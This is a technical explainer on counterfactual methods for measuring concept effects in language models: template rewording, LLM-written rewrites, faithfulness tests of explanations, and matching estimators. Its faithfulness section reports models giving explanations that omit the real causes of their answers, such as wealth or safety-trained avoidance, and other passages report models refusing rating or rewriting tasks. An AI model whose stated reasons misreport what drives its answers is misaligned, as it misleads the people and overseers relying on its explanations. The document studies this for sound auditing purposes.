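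The extra sentence doesn't correct the comparison, though, because subtracting 0.70 from both labelled scores leaves the difference between them at 0.02. Comparing "a CEO" with "a Black CEO" would be closer to ordinary usage, but it mixes the effect of race with the effect of mentioning race at all. The phrase "a CEO" also covers executives of every race, not just white ones.

### Does rewording the template change the result?

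Even a perfect word swap measures the effect only in the sentence where it is made. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded published templates by hand and repeated the measurements on RoBERTa. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation." The researchers kept the new versions that a majority of a small group of language-processing experts approved.

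The sentiment analysis test compared predictions for male and female versions of each sentence. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 gave a different result from the original. Nine went from a significant difference in favour of men to no significant difference, three went the other way, and one reversed to favour women. Many of these changes may have been small, since an effect can cross the threshold of significance after a slight change in size, and only one rewording reversed a significant effect.

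The other tasks showed larger changes. One test of natural language inference had about two million sentence pairs, all from one template. No pair gave information about a person's gender, so the correct answer was always "neutral". The difference in the share of neutral answers between female and male words changed from −0.114 with the original wording to 0.175 when the researchers put the sentences into the passive.

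They also tested which traits RoBERTa associates with men when it fills in a missing word. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", it associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. The scores corrected for how readily the model predicts words like "he" and "she" overall, so that tendency doesn't explain these differences.

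The four rewordings of that template averaged 52.5%, with a standard deviation of 34.5 points. The standard error of the average is therefore about 17 points, too large to tell whether the model usually associates positive traits with men or with women. Some of the spread may also be a reasonable response to changes in meaning. Seshadri and colleagues required only that the meaning stay similar, and changing "is" to "was" can alter it slightly, since a person who "was" kind may no longer be.

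The two million sentences were no protection, because they all shared one wording. If an analyst uses $T$ templates with $n$ pairs each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Tn}}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between templates and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation between pairs from the same template. Suppose these are 0.10 and 0.30. One template with two million pairs has a standard error of 0.10, while 20 templates with only 100 pairs each have one of 0.023. This assumes that the templates are a fair sample of the wordings the analyst cares about. Twenty variations on one sentence are not.

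Rewording a template can also make current models refuse to answer. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) includes a test in which two models rated the people of 500 places on qualities such as intelligence, using a template with a slot for the place. One model, GPT-6 Luna, had shown almost no bias because it rated nearly every place around 5. The researchers tried four new wordings in case the models had learned to behave well on the published one, and found no sign of this. But when the scale was reversed and the places were given as coordinates, GPT-6 Luna refused 61% of the questions about intelligence, compared with 10% under the original wording.

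Refusals can bias a name-swap audit even if every recorded score is accurate. If a model refuses to rate some applications with Black names but rates the same applications with white names, dropping the incomplete pairs changes which applications the average covers and hides a difference in treatment. The auditor should report each group's refusal rate alongside the difference in scores.

### Choosing names and templates

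The auditor should test the names before using them. A survey can show which race, class and age people associate with each name. Asking the model under test to guess these traits in a separate prompt is also useful, because its associations matter more here than people's. A correct guess doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it scores an application, but if the model can't guess a trait from a name, the name is a poor signal of that trait.

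The auditor can choose from the names that pass to build sets that are similar in class, age and familiarity, with many names in each. With twenty names per group, the auditor can see whether the gap appears across most of them or comes from two or three unusual ones. If the groups can't be balanced, the auditor can at least compare names of the same class, as in the invented example.

The sentences around the names need to vary as much as the names do. Templates tend to be short and express a single idea, so a name makes up a large part of what the model reads. In a two-page résumé, the same name appears alongside a degree, four jobs and a list of skills, so its effect could be smaller. Testing the same names in templates and in real applications would show whether this difference matters for the model under test. The real applications need to be checked for other clues to the person's identity,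 such as a women's college or a pronoun in a reference.

The confidence interval should reflect the choice of names and templates. One way to do this is to repeatedly resample both lists with replacement, recalculate the average effect each time, and see how much it varies.

An audit should also report how much the gap varies across templates, alongside the average. For example, it could state that white names scored 2.1 points higher on average, that the gap ranged from −0.4 to 4.0 across 20 templates, and that it favoured white names in 17 of them. If a rewording reverses the gap, the report should show that template in full, since readers may notice a change in meaning that the auditor missed.

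## Counterfactuals written by language models

A word swap can change the name on a résumé, but making a complaint angrier or an answer more helpful means rewriting sentences, because these concepts run through the whole text. A language model can do this in seconds for almost any concept the analyst can describe, but it may change other things too.

### From trained editors to plain instructions

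Early tools of this kind were models trained specifically to edit text. Polyjuice, which Tongshuang Wu and colleagues released in 2021, was a version of the small language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences. A user picked a type of change from a short list, such as negation or deletion, and could mark the words to replace. These types specified only the form of the edit, so a user who wanted to change a particular concept, such as a waiter's politeness, had to pick out the results that happened to change it.

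Gat and colleagues describe earlier automatic tools as limited to simple local changes. Most later work, like theirs, instead gives a general-purpose model an instruction in ordinary language.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* tests a different use of such instructions, in which a model edits a question to change its own answer. In one example from the 2025 paper, a model had to revise a word problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25, but when it solved its own version, it got 26. Even a successful edit can't be used to estimate the effect of a concept, because the model chose the edit to change the answer.

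### What should the instruction say?

The shortest prompt specifies only the change, such as "Make the service good," and leaves tone, length and spelling up to the model.

A longer prompt lists what must stay fixed. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) studies how far language models that grade answers respond to style instead of quality, which requires pairs that differ only in style. Its prompt for shortening a text asks the rewriter to cut redundancy but keep the claims, sentiment and numbers. A program then discards pairs that fail automatic checks. A rewriter could still follow every instruction in such a prompt and change something it doesn't list, for example by correcting typos.

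The prompt can also specify which consequences may follow, as in Gat and colleagues' instruction that a milder cough could affect the sore throat. Without this, the rewrites may correspond to a different effect from the one the analyst defined. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual answer as one in which a changed attribute can affect other features, which corresponds to a total effect. But its prompts are designed to minimize changes to other attributes, which is closer to a direct effect. The paper calls the rewrites imperfect approximations.

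Rewriting prompts are riskier when they also ask for a particular result. In one template from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), a language model receives two responses with their scores and must improve the weaker one on a single attribute. It must change nothing else, yet the new version must be better than the other response. If the attribute is friendliness and the weaker response contains a factual error, the model may have to correct the error to make the response good enough. That might not matter when the aim is to find a reward model's mistakes, but it would inflate an estimate of the effect of friendliness.

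An analyst can generate several versions of a counterfactual to get a range of wordings, but the rewriter's settings affect how much they vary. Matton and colleagues set their rewriter's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Repeating a prompt at zero gives nearly the same text each time, so an analyst who wants variety has to raise the temperature or ask for different wordings.

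### What goes wrong in the rewrites

Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit questions about social situations and medical cases. They publish several of the edits, including these:

| Intended change | What GPT-4o did | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the races of a Black man and a White woman | Turned them into a White woman and a Black man | Gender changed too |
| Remove a patient's gender | Deleted "man" but kept "he" and "his" | The text still reveals the gender |
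| Remove a patient's vital signs | Also deleted the body mass index, but kept a later blood pressure reading | Removed too much and too little |
| Remove the finding of a mass on an ultrasound | Deleted the finding, but the question still asks about "this adnexal mass" | The question no longer makes sense |
| Remove the finding of a dilated bile duct | Wrote that "the findings are unknown" | Added a new claim |

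Matton and colleagues give the first four as examples of errors. The last comes from a random sample of their edits and shows how hard it is to remove information cleanly. Stating that an ultrasound had unknown findings is different from never mentioning the result, because a doctor who reads that the findings are unknown might order another scan.

Language models can also change a text too little. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, studied whether angrier posts about personal disputes receive harsher verdicts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the posts because GPT did not change the level of anger much. Using GPT's rewrites would have made anger seem less important than it is.

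An outright refusal is easier to notice, but it can also bias the result. Suppose extra anger raises the chance of a harsh verdict by 30 percentage points for the most hostile fifth of posts and by 10 points for the rest, an average of 14. If the rewriter refuses to rewrite that most hostile fifth, the estimate will be 10 points, even if every rewrite it produces is perfect. The analyst should report which texts the rewriter refused as well as how many.

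Editing one concept can also change related ones. Guo and colleagues warn that making a post angrier may also make it more toxic. To address the rewriter's general effect on style, they had Claude rephrase the original posts at the same level of anger. Both versions in each comparison were then machine-written, so any polish Claude gave to both would largely cancel, but extra toxicity would remain because it appears only in the angrier version.

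Changing a text's style usually alters far more of it than changing a fact. Yang and colleagues measured edits to medical case descriptions in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads. In one description, swapping the patient's gender changed 1 of 58 tokens. Making the language sound uncertain typically took edits equal to 57% of the original's length, and making it colourful took 53%. The most extreme colourful rewrite reached 571%, mostly because of added text. Many of these changes may be necessary, since colourful language needs extra words, but each added sentence could also introduce a new symptom or make an existing one sound worse.

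### Which words travel with a concept?

Some off-target changes affect attributes that usually accompany the concept being changed. A rewriter that turns a male lawyer into a female one might also change her speciality, because it learned from texts in which women are associated with certain kinds of law. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) developed a way to make such associations visible.

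One method uses an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The method shifts the numbers for men's biographies so that, as a group, they have the same average and spread as those for women's. Another model turns the shifted numbers back into text by writing a draft, then repeatedly encoding it, comparing the result with the target numbers and revising. The method doesn't specify which words express gender, so the new text shows what the encoder associates with gender.

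One original biography describes a male lawyer in Florida who handles "a variety of different issues". After the shift, the lawyer becomes "Ms." and her practice areas include family law. With a stronger shift, she works entirely in family law, including child custody.

Not every difference comes from the change of gender, because turning numbers back into text is itself inaccurate. It can alter dates and places, for example. Avitan and colleagues therefore also reconstructed each biography without shifting its gender, and compared word frequencies in the two sets:

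$$\log\frac{\text{frequency of the word after the gender shift}}{\text{frequency of the word after reconstruction alone}}$$

A positive value means that the shift made the word more common. When men's biographies became women's, the words that increased most included "maternal" and "domestic" as well as "she's" and "Mrs", while "prof", "enterprise" and "hardware" became rarer. When women's biographies became men's, "developer" became more common. Doctors whose biographies changed from male to female often went from "Dr." to "Ms".

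Using that last kind of pair in a hiring audit would be a serious mistake. A model that gives credit for a doctorate would score the woman lower even if it ignored gender, and the audit would report the difference as gender bias. Calling the result a total effect wouldn't fix this. Women's biographies mention family law more often, but that doesn't mean this lawyer would have practised it if he had been a woman.

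The shift usually changed the apparent gender. Readers thought 86% of the men's biographies were about women after the shift, compared with 10% before. The share of women's biographies that readers thought were about men rose from 3% to 82%.

Machine-written text can also be much more predictable than the original, even without a gender shift. Avitan and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. GPT-2's average perplexity was 105 for the original biographies and 53 for the reconstructions without a gender shift. Shifting the gender made little further difference, with averages between 49 and 53. Comparing an original with its counterfactual would therefore mix the effect of gender with the effect of more predictable prose. The reconstructions probably lost some detail as well, since a profession classifier was 86.4% accurate when trained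 on the originals and 81.5% when trained on the reconstructions.

These texts are too inaccurate to serve as counterfactuals in most audits, but the word lists suggest what to look for in other rewrites. An analyst who prompts a model to change the gender in a text can count how often it also changes titles, specialities and words about family. The lists come from one encoder and one collection of biographies, though, so another rewriter may change different words.

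### How often do errors occur, and do better models make fewer?

Matton and colleagues checked 50 of GPT-4o's edits in each of their two sets of questions for incoherent questions, incomplete changes and changes to other concepts. They found errors in 6% of the social edits and 10% of the medical ones. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be from 1% to 17% for the social edits and from 3% to 22% for the medical ones.

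Even a 6% rate of faulty edits can matter when the effect is small. If each faulty edit raises the probability of an answer by 50 percentage points, the estimated average effect will be three points too high. That error is as large as the biggest racial gap Gao and colleagues found in any of the newer models in their hiring audit.

The checks also covered only whether the edited question made sense and changed the right concepts. An edit that also smoothed a sentence or corrected a typo could therefore pass, although a model might respond to either change.

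There is little direct evidence on whether stronger rewriters have reduced these problems. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, adapted Matton and colleagues' method to a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The model often confused which answer option referred to which person, so they rewrote all the questions to call the people "Person 1" and "Person 2".

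The prompts also include long warnings against inventing facts, returning the text unchanged, and deleting the wrong half of a phrase such as "gay man". Following these rules can produce odd sentences. For example, the recommended way to remove wealth from a sentence about "a rich man and a low-income man" is to write "a man and a man".

Better models will probably make fewer slips such as leaving "he" in a text that should not reveal gender. Other flaws have less to do with ability. A model that corrects typos because its training rewarded clean prose may keep doing so however capable it becomes, and the analyst will still have to specify whether the rewrite is meant to measure a direct or a total effect. A fair test would give old and new models the same texts and prompts, then have people judge the rewrites without knowing which model wrote them. Many studies don't use the strongest available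 rewriter anyway. Shin and Sala's 2026 study, for example, used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

### An application: do models give their real reasons?

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues tested the explanations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

For each question, GPT-4o first listed the concepts that might affect the answer. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man have signed up to help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The question is which of them is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o identified three concepts: the men's wealth, their tasks and the activity they had signed up for.

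GPT-4o then wrote two kinds of counterfactual. A replacement swapped the information about the two people, so that the rich man asked for help. A removal deleted it, so that a reader could no longer tell who was rich. The researchers used only removals for the medical questions, because it is hard to judge what a small change in a clinical value should mean.

Each model answered every original and edited question 50 times. The researchers defined the causal effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ as

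$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

where $V$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c'}$ is the edited question and $Y$ is the model's answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if they are identical, and about 0.51 if an edit turns a 90–10 split between two answers into an even one.

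As with absolute changes, random variation in this measure doesn't average out. If an edit changes nothing, two sets of 50 responses will still differ by chance, and with three possible answers a direct calculation would give an effect of about 0.04 on average. Matton and colleagues got steadier estimates by analysing all the questions together with a hierarchical regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y_0)}=\alpha_{x,y}+\beta_{x,C,y}\,I,\qquad \beta_{x,C,y}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_K)$$

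Here $y_0$ is the answer chosen as a baseline, and $I$ is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of the edit on the odds of answer $y$. The parameter $\sigma_K$, the typical size of an effect for concepts in category $K$, connects the questions. The categories for the social questions are identity, behaviour and context.

If edits to time and place rarely change the answers, $\sigma_K$ for context is small, and the regression treats an isolated large effect as mostly noise. If edits to identity often change them, the regression keeps its estimates of those effects closer to the raw data. The average of $\beta$ is zero because the same concept may favour one person in one question and the other person in the next.

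Pooling also lets faulty edits affect other estimates. If several edits to a location accidentally changed someone's gender, $\sigma_K$ for context would rise, and the regression would remove less noise from all the other context effects.

GPT-4o also read each model's explanations and recorded how often they gave each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between these citation rates and the causal effects. With only a few concepts per question, a single correlation is unreliable, so a second hierarchical regression combined the questions into one score per model:

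| Model | Social questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to say with confidence which model's explanations are the most faithful. The results for individual questions are more informative. In the bake sale question, all of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the men's tasks, and none mentioned their wealth. But the estimated effect of the tasks was only 0.03, compared with 0.64 for wealth, and the faithfulness score was −0.34.

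The two kinds of edit help to explain this. GPT-4o almost always answered the original question with "undetermined" and said that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was no clearer. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught it to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity, but its explanations did not give this reason. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich, and its explanations never mentioned wealth as a reason.

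As a check, the researchers looked at five questions with clear answers, such as who stayed in the car when the text states it. All three models scored 0.95, as expected when the evidence determines the answer and the explanation cites that evidence.

### How a faulty edit can mislead us about an explanation

The method depends on accurate edits, because one bad edit can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful, or the reverse. Suppose two hiring models both cite skills in 90% of their explanations, age in 30% and gender in none. Model A ignores gender, while Model B relies on it as much as on skills. The rewriter's gender edit for Model A accidentally changes the applicant's skills too, which can make the model seem to rely on gender. Its edit for Model B leaves the gender unchanged, so the model's reliance on gender goes undetected and its explanations seem faithful.

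| | Model A, true effect | Model A, measured | Model B, true effect | Model B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gender | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness score | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Model A's honest explanations appear to hide a gender bias, and Model B's misleading ones get a nearly perfect score.

The edits that Matton and colleagues publish can produce both kinds of error. One edit swaps the Black man and the White woman in a question about who was trying to buy drugs. For GPT-4o, this swap had an estimated effect of 1.24, compared with 0.51 for changing gender alone. If the researchers had reported 1.24 as the effect of race, they would have concluded that the model's explanations omitted more racial bias than they had measured. They noticed the error and relabelled the concept as race and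 gender together.

A removal can also fail because the remaining text still implies the removed information. In one medical question, GPT-4o deleted the statement that a patient was anorexic but left her refusal to eat and her claim to be fat. All three models cited the eating disorder in every explanation, yet its measured effect was at most 0.04. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the disorder, so the explanations may have been more faithful than their score indicates. In another question, the leftover "he" and "his" could hide the influence of gender, which the explanations never mention, and make them seem more faithful than they are.

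Reordering the answer options can also distort the estimated effect. One question asks which of two friends, a lesbian and a bisexual woman, will probably change her sexual orientation. GPT-4o swapped the two in the opening sentence and in the options, but not in the sentence that describes the bisexual friend as more open-minded. The edited question therefore describes the same two people in a different order. A model that chose the bisexual friend both times would switch from option A to option B, and comparing its answers by letter would count this as a large effect of sexual orientation.

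Luo and colleagues' neutral labels prevent this problem, because "Person 1" remains the same option after every edit. They also use rewriting to make explanations more faithful. Their system removes every concept that a model's explanation doesn't mention, then runs the model on the edited question. For one model, Gemma-4-12B, this raised the faithfulness score on social questions from 0.62 to 0.82, although the intervals overlap. But Qwen3.5-27B both removed the concepts and wrote the counterfactuals for the test. If Qwen misses the same clue to a person's gender in both steps, the model being tested can keep using that clue while the test shows no effect. Using a different rewriter for the test would make such shared errors less likely.

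## Matching existing texts instead of editing them

Matching uses an existing text in place of a rewritten one. To estimate the effect of good service, the analyst pairs each review that complains about the service with a similar one that praises it. A diner wrote the second review, so it can't contain a rewriter's habits, such as unusually predictable prose. Finding a match was also up to 1,000 times faster than generating a rewrite in Gat and colleagues' tests.

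The drawback is that two reviews by different people differ in many ways. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as an example of a valid match. Both reviews praise the food and the ambiance, but the dishes, the wording and the strength of the praise are different. Differences unrelated to service average out over many pairs, but those that tend to accompany good service remain.

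Statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) divides matching into four steps: define similarity, find the matches, check them, and then estimate the effect. The first three steps should not use the outcomes, because an analyst who has seen the outcomes could try several sets of matches and keep the one that gives the result they want. With a language model, this means finalizing the matches before looking at the model's outputs.

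### Matching on labels

The simplest method is to find a text with the same labels on every concept except the target. If the target is service and a review is positive about food and ambiance, negative about service and silent about noise, its match must be positive about service and have the same labels on the other three concepts. When several reviews qualify, the analyst picks one at random. Abraham and colleagues included this method in CEBaB as a baseline, and it did better than most of the more elaborate explanation methods they tested.

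Exact matches become scarce as the number of labels grows. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with groups of 671 and 523 people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categories. In CEBaB, four concepts with three values each allow 81 combinations. Gat and colleagues searched a pool of about 730 reviews, an average of nine per combination, but the reviews are unevenly spread, so some have no match.

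The choice of labels also determines which effect the pairs measure. Stuart advises against matching on anything that the treatment may have changed. In the cough example, an analyst who wants the total effect should therefore not require the two patients to have equally sore throats, but one who wants the direct effect should.

Even pairs with identical labels can differ systematically. Suppose that, among reviews with positive food labels, 70% of those with good service praise the food warmly, but only 40% of those with bad service do. If warm praise adds half a star to the model's rating, the estimated effect of service will be 0.15 stars too high. A finer label, such as a five-point scale for food, would reduce this error but leave fewer matches.

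Wrong labels cause a larger problem than one might expect. Abraham and colleagues used classifiers to predict the labels for their matches, and any classifier makes some mistakes. Take the invented model from the beginning, which adds one star for good service and two for good food. Good-service reviews praise the food 80% of the time and bad-service ones 30% of the time. Now suppose the food label is wrong for 10% of reviews, whichever way it should go:

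| Food label | Share of bad-service reviews with this label | Food really praised, bad service | Food really praised, good service | Error in the service effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praised | 34% | 79% | 97% | 0.36 stars |
| Not praised | 66% | 5% | 31% | 0.52 stars |

Matching each bad-service review to a good-service one gives an average effect of 1.47 stars, when the true effect is 1. Without matching, the estimate would be 2, so a 10% error rate in the labels leaves almost half of the bias in place. Collecting more reviews wouldn't help, because their labels would contain the same kind of mistakes.

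### Learning from thousands of matches

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, use matches as training data. A causal proxy model starts as a copy of the model to be explained, and the researchers then train it on two tasks. Given an ordinary review, it must reproduce the original model's output. Given the same review with an added marker, such as one for "service becomes positive", it must predict the original model's output for the counterfactual review. In symbols, the training minimises

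$$\mathrm{CE}\big(N(x),\,P(x)\big)+3\,\mathrm{CE}\big(N(\tilde x),\,P(x;t)\big)$$

where $N$ is the original model, $P$ the proxy, $t$ the marker and $\tilde x$ the approximate counterfactual. CE, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two outputs agree. After training, the proxy needs only the review and the marker to estimate an effect.

A second version reserves part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept. To simulate good service, the researchers replace the service part with the one the proxy computes for another review with good service. Both versions performed about equally well.

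Wu and colleagues trained the proxies either on human edits from CEBaB or on pairs of unedited reviews whose labels differed for only one concept. They then compared the estimated effects with the effects from human-written counterfactuals. The table shows the average distance between the two for the version with markers, so lower numbers are better:

| Model explained | One sampled match, no proxy | Proxy trained on sampled pairs | Proxy trained on human edits |
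|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The first two columns of results rely on the same kind of match, but the proxy does much better, probably because of averaging. The proxy can't predict from a review whether its match will happen to mention pizza, so it learns the typical output over many matches. That output still reflects systematic differences, such as warmer praise of the food.

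Human edits improve the results further, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the counterfactuals matters. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The 74,574 sampled pairs come from only 1,755 reviews, so each review appears about 85 times on average, while the 19,684 human pairs draw on 11,728 texts. The test also treats human edits as the standard, so a proxy trained on human edits scores higher if it learns the editors' habits.

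Sampled pairs increased error more for GPT-3. Wu and colleagues showed it examples and asked it to write counterfactuals. Its error for BERT was 0.71 when the examples were sampled pairs and 0.45 when they were human edits. Presumably, GPT-3 keeps less of the original review when the entire review changes in the examples.

### Matching on a propensity score

When there are too many features for exact matches, the analyst can combine them into one number. The *propensity score* is the probability that a text has the target concept, given its other features $z$:

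$$e(z)=P(C=\text{good}\mid z)$$

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced the propensity score in 1983. They proved that among texts with the same score, the features in $z$ have the same distribution whether or not the text has the concept. Matching on the score therefore balances the two groups on all those features at once.

Two texts can have the same propensity score and still differ. Suppose good food and a quiet room are equally strong signs of good service. A review of good food in a noisy room then has the same score as a review of bad food in a quiet one. If the model adds two stars for good food and half a star for a quiet room, matching these two reviews produces an error of 1.5 stars. The opposite mismatch is equally common, so the errors cancel in the average effect, but the estimates for individual texts are poor.

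Gary King and Richard Nielsen made a stronger objection in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* (2019). They compare propensity matching to an experiment that assigns treatments by coin toss, and matching on the features themselves to an experiment that pairs similar subjects before assigning treatments. Analysts often discard the pairs whose scores differ most. Once the groups are about as balanced as a coin toss would make them, discarding more pairs this way is almost random with respect to the features, so the balance gets worse and the result depends more on the analyst's modelling choices.

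John Ripollone and colleagues tested this warning in 2018 on two sets of American insurance claims, while King and Nielsen's argument was circulating as a working paper. The imbalance sometimes grew as they discarded pairs, but the usual limits on the difference in scores stopped the process near the point of best balance. The method is still common in medicine. *Frameworks and methods for estimating the causal effect of clinical treatment*, a review of orthopaedic research, found that 804 of 858 eligible studies used it.

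With text, it is easy to calculate the score from the wrong features. Gat and colleagues calculated it with a classifier whose input was the whole review, including the passage about the service. Such a classifier will usually give complaints about the waiter a score near 0 and praise a score near 1. The good-service review with the score closest to a complaint's is then one that is ambiguous to the classifier or misclassified. In their tests, this method did slightly worse than choosing a good-service review at random.

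### Matching on an embedding

Labels and scores discard most of what a review says. An embedding keeps more of it, and the analyst can simply choose the review with the new concept value whose embedding is closest to the original's. Gat and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a match by their average error, again measured against human-written counterfactuals:

| How the match is chosen | One match | Average of ten matches |
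|---|---|---|
| At random among reviews with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score from the whole text | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Same labels on the other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Closest in a general-purpose embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Closest in an embedding trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Closest in an embedding trained for matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |

All of these errors are well above the roughly 0.3 for a single machine-written rewrite.

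The embedding trained on star ratings probably fails because it puts reviews with similar ratings close together. For a three-star review that praises the food and complains about the waiter, the closest good-service review tends to be another three-star review, perhaps one with mediocre food. The model under test gives both three stars, so the estimated effect of service is zero.

A general-purpose embedding can have a milder form of the same problem, because it also reflects service and tone. The good-service reviews closest to a bad-service review may be those that praise the waiter only faintly or complain about something else.

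Gat and colleagues therefore trained an embedding for each target concept, using four groups of texts for every review:

| Group | Example for "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals written by ChatGPT | the same review with a friendly waiter |
| Valid matches, with the same labels on the other concepts | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Edits that change the wrong concept | the same review without the decor |
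| Invalid matches, with different labels on the other concepts | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

The training pushes the groups into this order of similarity to the original. It does so with six loss terms, each of which compares a group $A$ that should be closer with a group $B$ that should be further away:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_{a\in A}e^{s(x,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A}e^{s(x,a)/\tau}+\sum_{b\in B}e^{s(x,b)/\tau}}$$

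Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With $\tau=0.1$, a similarity of 0.9 to a counterfactual and 0.5 to an invalid match gives a loss of 0.02. If the two similarities were reversed, the loss would be 4.02. Training therefore moves the embeddings of the review with the friendly waiter and the one with the rude waiter close together, which makes the embedding depend little on the service.

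Matching needs the language model only for training, and may not need it even then. Accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed when the researchers left out all machine-written edits, or when they replaced the human concept labels with ChatGPT's. But when they added faulty edits to the pool, an embedding trained without similar edits of the wrong concept often preferred a faulty edit to a valid match.

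The pool of candidate texts seems to limit the method most, because ordinary reviews usually don't include a close counterfactual. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. This suggests that the embedding usually picks a close counterfactual when one is available, though finding an edit may not require a specially trained embedding, since an edit shares many words with its original.

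The pool also mattered in their second test, which used tweets about political subjects. The researchers allowed only matches on a different subject, so a tweet about feminism might be matched with one about climate change. The trained embedding had an average error of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for a random match.

### Why close matches are hard to find

Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens worked out how slowly the problem shrinks as the pool grows. In *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2006), they showed that inexact matches leave a bias that can shrink as slowly as

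$$N^{-1/k}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $k$ the number of continuous features to match on. At that rate, halving the bias takes $2^k$ times as many texts. That is twice as many for one feature, 32 times as many for five and 1,024 times as many for ten. Gat and colleagues' pool of 730 reviews would have to grow to about 750,000.

Random error shrinks faster than the bias, in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. With 100 times as many texts, random error falls by a factor of 10, but with ten features the bias may fall by a factor of only 1.6, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

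Embeddings often have several hundred dimensions, but texts aren't spread evenly through all of them. If they were, the search would be hopeless. The number of independent ways in which the texts vary is therefore a better guide to $k$ than the number of dimensions. For restaurant reviews, that number could still easily be more than ten.

Abadie and Imbens proposed a remedy in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2011). The analyst fits a regression to the texts with the new concept value, predicting the outcome from the other features, and uses it to adjust for the remaining differences within each pair:

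$$\hat\tau_i=f(\tilde x_i)+\hat m(z_i)-\hat m(\tilde z_i)-f(x_i)$$

Here $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ are the features of the original and the match, and $\hat m$ is the regression's prediction. Suppose an original review has 150 words and a rating of 2.9, while its match has 90 words and a rating of 4.2. Among good-service reviews, each extra word is associated with a rating 0.005 stars lower. A match as long as the original would have a rating of about 3.9, so the estimated effect falls from 1.3 stars to 1.0.

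The regression only has to adjust for the remaining differences between a text and its match, so it can be fairly crude if the matches are close. It can't correct for unmeasured features. Stuart likewise recommends combining matching with regression. In the simulations in *Optimizing matching and analysis combinations for estimating causal effects* (Colson, Rudolph and colleagues, 2016), full matching followed by a doubly robust analysis gave the best results. Full matching sorts all the data into small groups that each contain both treated and untreated cases. A doubly robust analysis uses a model of the outcome and a model of the treatment, and only one of them has to be correct.

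### When the features reveal the target concept

Both matching and regression need *overlap*, meaning that texts with the same features sometimes have the target concept and sometimes don't. Overlap is impossible if an analyst tries to match on everything a text says, because two reviews with exactly the same words can't differ in how they describe the service. A nearest-neighbour search still returns a result for every review, so the lack of overlap is easy to miss.

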